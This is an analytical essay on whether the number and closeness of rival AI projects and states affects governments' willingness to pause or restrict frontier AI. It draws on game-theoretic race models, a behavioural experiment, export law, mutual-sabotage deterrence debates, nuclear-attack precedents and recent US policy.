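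The swamping model makes the problem worse, because two governments can have the same laws and inspectors and thirty developers each, yet one can end up with no violators and the other with thirty. The difference may come from chance or from how firmly each government acted at the beginning. Counts of closures are also unreliable. If developers fully believe a government's threat to close projects that break the rules, it doesn't need to close any, while a government whose threat they only half believe may be closing projects all year.

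Researchers could reduce the problem by studying what governments did after the number of projects rose for reasons outside their control, such as a sudden fall in training costs or the publication of a powerful model abroad.

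## Fear of falling behind rival states

A government usually cannot restrict other states' AI projects. If it pauses its own while other states continue, its companies may lose sales and its armed forces may lose an advantage, while its citizens still face much of the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites an example of this argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost all economically useful work) would give China an enormous advantage. As evidence, the institute cited Alibaba's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

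The more rivals a state has, the less likely they are all to follow if it pauses AI development. Suppose each rival has an independent 80% chance of following. The chance that every rival follows is 80% with one rival, 33% with five and 17% with eight. A government that would pause only if everyone else did would therefore become less willing to pause as the number of rivals grew. In reality, states watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A government may also need only its strongest rivals to stop.

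### A model of two states

Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. One of them then builds superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both states. If the winner paused, there is no such risk. The choice depends on four quantities:

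- The capability gap, Δ, is the leading state's advantage over the other. It is 0 when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm from a catastrophe. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how closely the result follows from capability and speed.

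In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one state always wins, so σ measures how much luck affects which state it is. They describe σ instead as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause. If one races alone, its chance rises to 82%, but 15% of those wins end in catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, a state does better to match its rival's pause if C is above 1.59.

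Pausing while the rival races is much less attractive. The state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and its project is also risky. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above 8.86.

The general conditions use P, a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state matches its rival's pause if

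C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

and pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Here s, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85, and B is (1 − s)/σ, the boost from racing. These conditions produce four possible outcomes, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each wants to do whatever the other does, so they may both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The table applies the formulas to four cases.

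| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |
| Level, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Never | Above 5.91 |
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Never | Above 2.16 |

A smaller prize or more luck makes a joint pause easier. A capability gap has a mixed effect. Equally capable states can agree to pause at a lower C than unequal ones, but the pause depends on trust until C reaches 8.86. With a capability gap of 0.2, the laggard needs a higher C before it will stop racing, but the pause no longer depends on trust once C exceeds 3.56, because the leader would then pause whatever the laggard did.

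These thresholds are not very high, since human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. But a government's choice depends on how its officials see the danger, and many may not believe the 15% figure, which the authors derive from surveys of AI researchers. The authors note that median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5%. At a 5% risk, two equal states would match each other's pause only if C were above 2.93, rather than 1.59. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

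### Adding more states

Roussel and colleagues consider two players a fair simplification for now because few states have the necessary computing power and talent. They expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium, citing the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, but they do not derive this result.

A simple extension of the paper's formulas, not included in the paper itself, supports the expectation. If n equal states all make the same choice, each has a 1/n chance of winning, so P becomes 1/n. The table keeps W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

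| States | Joins a pause by all the others if C is above | Pauses while all the others race if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3.14 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 3.66 | 16.8 |

Governments become less willing to pause as more states compete, but each added state makes less difference. A government will join a pause only if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough relative to how good winning would be. The third state raises the required ratio by 0.86 and the tenth by only 0.06, and the ratio never exceeds 4.18 however many states there are. A government that thought a catastrophe five times as bad as winning is good would therefore join a universal pause among any number of equal rivals, but every other government would have to take a similar view.

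### Rivals that slow down by themselves

States in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two rival firms that can adjust their speed continually. A disaster, which is possible only when capabilities are ahead of safety research, ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

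Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own progress, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's progress. Safety research advances at g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival still advances at top speed and reduces its profits at the full rate.

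The hazard, the rate at which disasters occur while firms race, has two thresholds. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, they are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is stable but a permanent joint slowdown is not. Between 0.5 and 1, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, permanent racing is unstable because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

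In the middle range, a firm that slows down alone may lose very little. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that briefly slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it kept racing. That loss is still enough to make it race, though both firms would be better off if both slowed down.

The calculation includes only profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also bore some of the losses to society. A government that cares about its citizens' lives should therefore slow down at a lower hazard than a firm would, unless it also values military superiority enough to cancel the difference.

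Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide their progress for six months and safety research advances at half their top speed, a firm that breaks a joint slowdown would be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rival found out. In the middle range, a joint slowdown lasts only if this delay is short enough. The paper suggests placing independent evaluators inside firms to report on unreleased systems. Governments might be less willing to accept such evaluators in a military programme.

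Extending the formulas to a third rival suggests it could have opposing effects. Each additional state would add a programme whose progress might be hidden. But if every rival's progress reduced a firm's profits, all the rivals would gain less by racing together. With α at 2 and β at 0.5, the hazard needed for a joint slowdown would fall from 0.75 with two rivals to 0.5 with three and 0.25 with four. The hazard needed for slowing down alone would stay at 1. This extrapolation is unproven, but if it holds, a government facing many rivals might favour a joint pause more strongly while remaining just as reluctant to pause alone.

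### Is the race worth winning?

Much of the fear of falling behind comes from the idea that the winner of a race to AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the advantage would be that large and argue that racing is generally against a state's own interests.

The paper starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then adjusts them. In this analysis, the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

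| Assumptions | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 each | Racer 4, other 0 | 2 each |
| With the added risks of racing | 3 each | Racer 4, other 0 | 1 each |
| With a decisive advantage less likely | 3 each | Racer 3, other 0 | 1 each |

The supporters think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Adding risks such as war, misuse, loss of control and less time for safety research makes a mutual race worse but doesn't change either state's best choice. The final adjustment does change it, because a state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. If the rival races, however, racing still scores 1, compared with 0 for holding back.

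Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes rivals more likely to join in. They take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to do so. In 2025 they did not think a race had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models had open weights. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

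Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. They point out that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments can easily misjudge who is ahead. A government that wrongly believes it has a close rival could be as reluctant to restrict AI development as one that actually has one.

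Doubts about a decisive advantage also affect the argument about numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state might need a very large lead to dominate others, and that rivals could prevent one by stealing or copying its models, or by sabotage. A large lead is harder to get when several rivals are close behind, so adding a strong competitor could reduce the winner's advantage. In the extension of Roussel's model, three equal states with W at 0.7 would agree to a joint pause at a C of 1.42, slightly lower than the 1.59 for two states with W at 1, because the smaller prize would more than offset the effect of the extra competitor.

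Governments can still worry about losing exports or a modest military advantage without believing that the winner will rule the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that such benefits exist but do not count pursuing them as racing to artificial general intelligence. Their argument is therefore weaker against a government that resists regulation for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Number or closeness

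Whether another rival affects a pause can depend on how far behind it is. In the extended model, suppose C is 2 and two equal states have agreed to pause when a third appears, 0.2 behind them in capability. The third state has a 6% chance of winning if all three pause and a 23% chance if it alone races, so it races. The two leaders then do better by racing too, and the pause collapses.

If the newcomer is 0.6 behind, it still races, but its chance of winning is below 1% and the leaders continue to pause. Several rivals that are very far behind could therefore affect a leading government less than one rival close enough to overtake it. A count that weights all foreign projects equally would not reflect this difference.

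A closer race is not always more dangerous, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology and decide when to deploy it. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the other state a chance to deploy first. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much hope, the shared risk would rise if the laggard caught up. When they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it neglects safety to get ahead, and the shared risk falls once it catches up.

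The pressure a government feels also depends on who its rivals are. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up with an American weapons programme, but that Russia might. Five new projects in allied countries could therefore put less pressure on a government than one in a hostile country. In their model, greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, whereas most other factors can raise or lower it depending on the circumstances.

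In these models, closeness and enmity matter more than the number of rivals, though none of the models tests how a real government weighs the three. Whether a government is ahead or behind also matters. In Roussel's model, a leader 0.2 ahead matches its rival's pause at any C, while the laggard does so only when C is above 3.56. Adding any number of rivals to two level states raises the required C by at most 2.59, not much more than the 1.97 increase for a state that falls 0.2 behind a single rival.

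### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in such a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

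The player with the most steps won 100 points, while any single round was worth at most 2.4. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 58% of the time on average. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference.

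The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. It comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned. In their fullest statistical model, when both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. That would raise a 58% chance of choosing unsafe development to 65%. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates suggest instead that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

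The opponent's last move was a more reliable predictor. Among players who had chosen safely in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were over 80% higher if the opponent had just chosen unsafely. This fits the idea that restraint depends on what rivals do, although the researchers caution that such associations do not prove causation.

The participants were individuals, not governments. Their average age was 28, and 44% were South African. They could earn a bonus of up to £5, and a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. But an AI disaster could harm people in every country, which gives a government more reason for caution. Each participant faced only one opponent.

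### Foreign rivals in export law

American export law takes foreign competitors into account. Under the Export Administration Regulations, foreign availability exists when a controlled country can get a comparable item from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. A finding of foreign availability can lead the Commerce Department to remove the control, although the president can keep it in place on national security grounds. Congress also recognised in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective.

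Foreign availability depends on the quality and volume of what foreign suppliers make, and only indirectly on how many suppliers there are. A single company that makes a comparable product in bulk may meet the test when ten small companies with inferior products do not. If officials applied the test consistently, their willingness to control an item could drop sharply when the first capable foreign supplier appeared and then change little as others followed.

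The Commerce Department used similar reasoning in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models (those whose weights are private). It did not control open weights, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. A single developer could therefore have narrowed the rule by publishing the weights of a stronger model, but additional open models weaker than the best one would not have changed its scope. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before companies had to comply with most of it, so there is little evidence of how tying controls to the best open model would have worked in practice.

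Anthropic used similar reasoning when it objected to the June 2026 order. But OpenAI, a competitor it named, is also American, so the government could have restricted both companies. The government doesn't have that option when the comparable model comes from a foreign developer.

The US government might see no point in blocking exports of a model that foreign buyers can get elsewhere, but still require safety tests before an American company trains a more dangerous one. The availability of similar models abroad weakens the case for safety tests only if the tests would slow American developers enough for rivals to overtake them, or if the same danger would reach Americans from abroad anyway.

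### Public support when rivals continue

Voters may also influence how much a government fears its rivals. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They report that about 60% supported the institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

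Support for a general pause may differ from support for a pause that China ignores. A survey experiment could measure the difference by randomly assigning people to three groups that read the same proposal. The first group would read only the proposal, the second would also learn that one foreign state planned to continue development, and the third would learn that five did. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of mentioning a rival, and comparing the last two would show whether the number of rivals mattered. The survey would also have to vary how far behind the rivals were, to separate the effect of their number from the effect of their closeness.

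## Agreement and coercion between states as their number grows

A government that would pause AI development only if its rivals did too can try to negotiate an agreement under which every state pauses, or it can threaten to damage foreign projects that go too far. Either approach may fail with nine rivals even if it would work with one.

### Why small groups agree more easily

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to provide too little of anything that benefits all their members, because each member gets only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution. A state that pauses dangerous AI research makes other states safer too. Among two equally exposed states, each gets half the benefit of its own pause, but among ten, each gets only a tenth and still bears all the losses from pausing.

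States also have to check that the others are complying. If each of n states inspects all the others, that takes n(n − 1) inspections. A common inspectorate needs only n, because it examines each state once and reports to all of them.

| States | Pairs | Inspections if every state checks every other | Inspections by a common inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 10 |

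A shared inspectorate saves ten states much of the work of inspecting one another, though it saves two states none. But its members have to trust it with their secrets, and in a group of ten a leak could help nine rivals instead of one. Inspectors can also only report a violation, which leaves the response to the member states. With two members it is obvious who must respond, but if one of ten cheats, each of the other nine may wait for another to act.

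Agreements among many countries are still possible. Nearly every country takes part in the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But giving up refrigerants was a much smaller sacrifice than forgoing a possible military advantage would be.

### What it costs to verify a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates when two rival countries could sustain a voluntary pause. The follower starts six months behind the leader. During the pause, both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume capabilities work, and monitoring might reveal this in time for the other to restart its own programme.

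Each country receives 3.2 points if it advances secretly and the other does not respond, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The pause can last only if the intensity of monitoring, m, satisfies two limits for both countries:

ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η

Here m is the average number of times a month that monitoring would catch a country if it were cheating. The response window, w, is the time a country has to respond to a secret advance. C is the payoff from a joint pause, R is the payoff from an open race, η is the cost of monitoring, and ξ measures the temptation to cheat. With these payoffs, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

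The left-hand limit is the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive, and the right-hand limit is the most that a country would pay for. With a window of 12 months and a price of 27, the limits are 0.032 and 0.056, so an agreement is possible. At the lower limit, monitoring has a 32% chance of exposing a cheat in time, which is enough to remove the gain from cheating. But a government might not accept a 68% chance that a secret advance would succeed. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

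The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding computing power. A follower that secretly resumed on the first day would need 12 months to catch the paused leader, but one that resumed after two years would need only 5.7 months. In the example, the agreement is sustainable only while the window is at least 6.9 months, which is the first 18.9 months of the pause. The table shows how this period changes with the price of monitoring and the time a country needs to restart.

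| Price of monitoring | Last month of a sustainable pause, immediate restart | Last month, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never sustainable | Never sustainable |

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, longer than any period in the table. An agreement can last longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research, because a safer pause is worth more to each. In Gan's example, this commitment extends the agreement to 25.5 months.

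Similar rivals have more trouble pausing. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so the pause can begin at half the baseline price of monitoring but not at the full price.

Gan chose these inputs to illustrate the model, so the dates are not forecasts. The dates also depend on how dangerous a race would be. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the pause is sustainable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

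Gan's model includes only two countries, but it suggests how a third could affect an agreement. The country with the strongest temptation relative to its response window determines the minimum monitoring needed, and the country that gains least determines the maximum the group can sustain. If the existing members' payoffs stay the same, a new member can raise the minimum or lower the maximum, but not the reverse.

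If three states each monitor two rivals at the original price per rival, each state's bill doubles, which makes the pause unsustainable from the start. A common inspectorate that charged each member for one inspection would keep each state's bill the same for any number of states.

Inspections alone would not give states a reason to punish violations. In Gan's example, a state that restarts after discovering a violation recovers strategic value worth 1.2 points but loses 0.8 points through spending and extra risk. If n equal states would share control after a race, the recovered value would be 2.4/n, or 0.8 with three states and 0.48 with five. Five states would therefore have no reason to carry out the threat to restart, and inspections would deter nobody. This rough extension keeps the danger of a race the same for any number of states and values control at four times everything else a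 state gains from survival. If control were worth ten times everything else, the threat would remain credible with up to seven states.

### Sharing technology with those behind

A leader can also reward other states for staying out of a race. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a leader that shares some discoveries with a laggard in exchange for the laggard giving up the most dangerous research. Regular cash payments can fail because the leader has no reason to continue them once it is too far ahead to catch, and the laggard knows this. A laggard that receives a single large payment can take the money and race anyway.

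Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when being first is very valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar offer to many states at once. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear energy, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Stafford and Trager report that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. They think civilian assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine, though they acknowledge that American and other alliances also protected many states without the bomb. Some critics believe the assistance spread knowledge useful for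 weapons.

Knowledge is a convenient reward when many states lag behind, because the leader can share a discovery with nine states almost as easily as with one. But the nine will be at different distances behind the leader, so a bargain that suits one may not suit another. Harmless AI research may also be harder to separate from dangerous research than nuclear power is from nuclear weapons.

### The threat of mutual sabotage

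States can also try to restrain one another by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system, and everyone could die if it lost control. Its rivals would therefore prefer to sabotage the project.

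If the major powers all understand this, none of them has much reason to bid for dominance, because each can expect to lose its project before finishing it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this situation already exists, since large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect. They want states to make it safer by agreeing which activities would provoke a response and how responses would escalate from covert interference to open attack.

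"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to work, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger it and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But the paper also argues that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections, which could show that a project is harmless.

Deterrence is meant for a few powerful states. It works on governments that weigh gains against losses and understand one another's limits. Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorists and small pariah states less predictable and want to deny them the means to build dangerous AI. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, while developers would protect their model weights and block malicious users. The precedent is nuclear policy, in which rival powers threatened each other but cooperated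 to keep fissile material away from terrorists.

The proposal therefore depends on keeping the number of dangerous projects small. If chip controls succeed, a few major powers need to deter only one another. If the controls fail, more projects will belong to groups that may not respond to threats. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that clear rules about escalation would then be a weak deterrent.

### Objections and a reply

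States may not see enough of one another's progress to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's chips, computing power and data centres may be unreliable signs of its progress, because a breakthrough can come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that overestimates a rival could attack a harmless project, and one that underestimates it could respond too late. Spying is also dangerous, because a state that watches a project closely enough to judge its progress may be able to copy it.

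In his argument about dispersed development, Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. Some of these laboratories have many sites. Even two states may therefore be hard to monitor, because a country with twelve developers gives foreign intelligence agencies more to follow than a country with one national project.

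The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, doubts that states could agree on a workable red line, the activity that would provoke sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives seven conditions for deterrence. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The state must believe that its rivals can act and that they will. It must also expect to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and must care enough about those losses and gains to change its plans.

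Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objects that rivals might then have too little time to react. Developers could also approach the line in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. MIRI would prefer earlier limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. These limits are easier to monitor, but they would delay some of AI's benefits.

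Threats of sabotage may also fail because carrying them out is dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that in 2018 the United States left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a very damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide that an American lead in AI was less frightening than nuclear war. Sabotage might also only delay a project. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both programmes but stopped neither. MIRI calls this a limited sample.

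Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt their proposal. They think inspections could eventually supplement espionage and sabotage. They add that most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond.

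Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines can be vague. American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would lead to a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons not to try. On escalation, they say small early responses would show resolve and give the target a chance to stop.

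Researchers at the RAND Corporation object that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by suffering sabotage, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that it might choose less risky methods to avoid an attack.

The reply suggests that a state can add to the danger without being a serious competitor. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading AI project or stealing its models. The reply does not discuss how many laboratories a state would have to watch.

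### Three, five or ten targets

Most of this debate concerns the United States and China. To see what might happen with more states, suppose that a government has a 90% chance of detecting and stopping any one foreign bid for dominance, and a 5% chance each year of mistaking a harmless foreign project for one. The table treats these chances as independent. Its last column counts the threats that would exist if every state, including this one, threatened every other.

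| Foreign targets | Chance of stopping every bid, if all make one | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Threats among all the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 2 |
| 3 | 73% | 14% | 12 |
| 5 | 59% | 23% | 30 |
| 10 | 35% | 40% | 110 |

If one rival's success with AI is enough for it to dominate everybody, a government facing ten determined rivals will probably fail to stop them all, even if it is good at stopping each one. It may then see little point in risking war over any of them. Chip controls or a treaty might look more attractive because they could restrict all ten at once.

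A government could set the same red line for three states or ten, but it would have to explain the line to each of them and persuade them that it would not make exceptions for its friends. Its intelligence agencies would need sources in each country. If several projects crossed the line at once, the government would have to act against all of them and prepare for retaliation from each. A state that obeyed would also worry about whether the others had.

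More states also means more potential saboteurs, which could strengthen deterrence, since a state bidding for dominance would have to evade all of them. But each might leave the job to another and avoid the retaliation. Suppose any one of k states can stop the bid, success is worth b to each of them, and the state that acts bears a cost c, which is less than b. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the states are alike and cannot coordinate, each acts with probability

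1 − (c/b)^(1/(k − 1))

If the burden of stopping a project is half the benefit, each state acts 50% of the time when there are two states, 29% with three, 16% with five and 7% with ten. The chance that nobody acts rises from 25% with two states to 46% with ten. A government's willingness to stop a foreign project can therefore fall as more governments become able to do so, even if the number of projects stays the same. Allies could avoid this by agreeing in advance who should act, and a state in much greater danger than the rest would have less reason to wait.

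### When states attacked nuclear programmes

The closest historical evidence comes from attacks meant to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds that states attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times after 1941. Most of the attacks happened during wars or wider confrontations. Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 came without warning.

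Governments considered many other attacks on nuclear programmes. The United States thought seriously about striking China's in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. India planned to attack a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s but called off the raid.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed attacks on nuclear programs that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had different foreign policy interests. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced the published result for earlier violent conflict.

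The number of other states seeking nuclear weapons is not one of the three factors, so the findings do not show whether a government facing five nuclear programmes is more or less willing to attack one of them than a government facing only one. Nobody seems to have tested this elsewhere.

The identity of the target mattered. Every attack on a country without nuclear weapons was on a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, which Fuhrmann attributes partly to the fact that the two countries had not fought a major war. Enmity could therefore matter more than the number of projects when a government considers sabotaging AI projects, as in the racing models.

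Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to deter states from attacking. That would weaken Wildeford and Delaney's objection to MAIM, but several of Fuhrmann's cases support the objection. The United States held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences, and India held back partly because it feared condemnation. The statistical result may differ because it counts plans for attacks as well as attacks, so it would include a government that prepared a strike and then backed out for fear of retaliation.

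States facing a common threat did not always act together. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian nuclear reactor. Bush refused because he expected a severe political reaction, and Israel bombed it instead. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African nuclear plant. The United States was unenthusiastic, and neither country attacked. Both cases fit the volunteer's dilemma, although the United States also saw less danger in these programmes than Israel and the Soviet Union did.

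The number of nuclear facilities in a country affects an attack's chance of success. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked them. Iran had at least six important ones, and Fuhrmann judged that an attack on its programme would be much less likely to succeed. The number of targets did not deter Israel and the United States from bombing several Iranian sites in June 2025.

An attack can also make the target more determined. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, Israel's 1981 strike led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons much more seriously, and Iraq was close to being able to build them when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. In that case, attacking one project did not reduce the number of dangerous projects for long.

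American policy in the 1960s suggests that governments may prefer a general rule when they expect many challengers. President John F. Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme, but he warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear states could rise greatly within a decade. The United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, rather than preparing to attack every country that might build a bomb. However, many of the likely nuclear states were American allies, so the United States would probably have chosen a treaty over force even if only a few countries had been likely to build one.

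## What governments have done as AI projects multiplied

Governments have had more than three years to react to a growing number of frontier AI developers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, twelve organisations had trained a model above that threshold. If the number of projects strongly affects governments' willingness to restrict them, the effect might be visible in what the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom did over those years.

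The table uses Epoch AI's counts and lists each developer under its parent company's country, so London-based Google DeepMind counts as American.

| Government | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | Developers scoring 150 or more, June 2026 | Main binding restriction on frontier developers | Main retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (federal) | 7 | 4 | Export order against one company, June 2026 | Withdrew that order, and the reporting duties of 2023 |
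| China | 3 | 3 | Security assessment for public services | Softened its draft rules in 2023 |
| EU | 1 | 0 | Duties on general-purpose models | Delayed its duties on high-risk uses |
| UK | 0 | 0 | None specific to frontier AI | Has not introduced the bill it promised in 2024 |

### Washington before and after DeepSeek

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government when they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had been trained with that many operations, and developers did not need permission to train one.

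Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, arguing that the order hindered innovation. The change of president therefore explains the withdrawal much better than new competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on the same day.

DeepSeek's release affected what American officials said and did. A week later, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Several states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, and in April the federal government began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls.

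One strong foreign competitor therefore seems to have made officials more willing to restrict foreign projects and given them another argument for leaving American ones alone. Averaging willingness over all projects would hide both changes.

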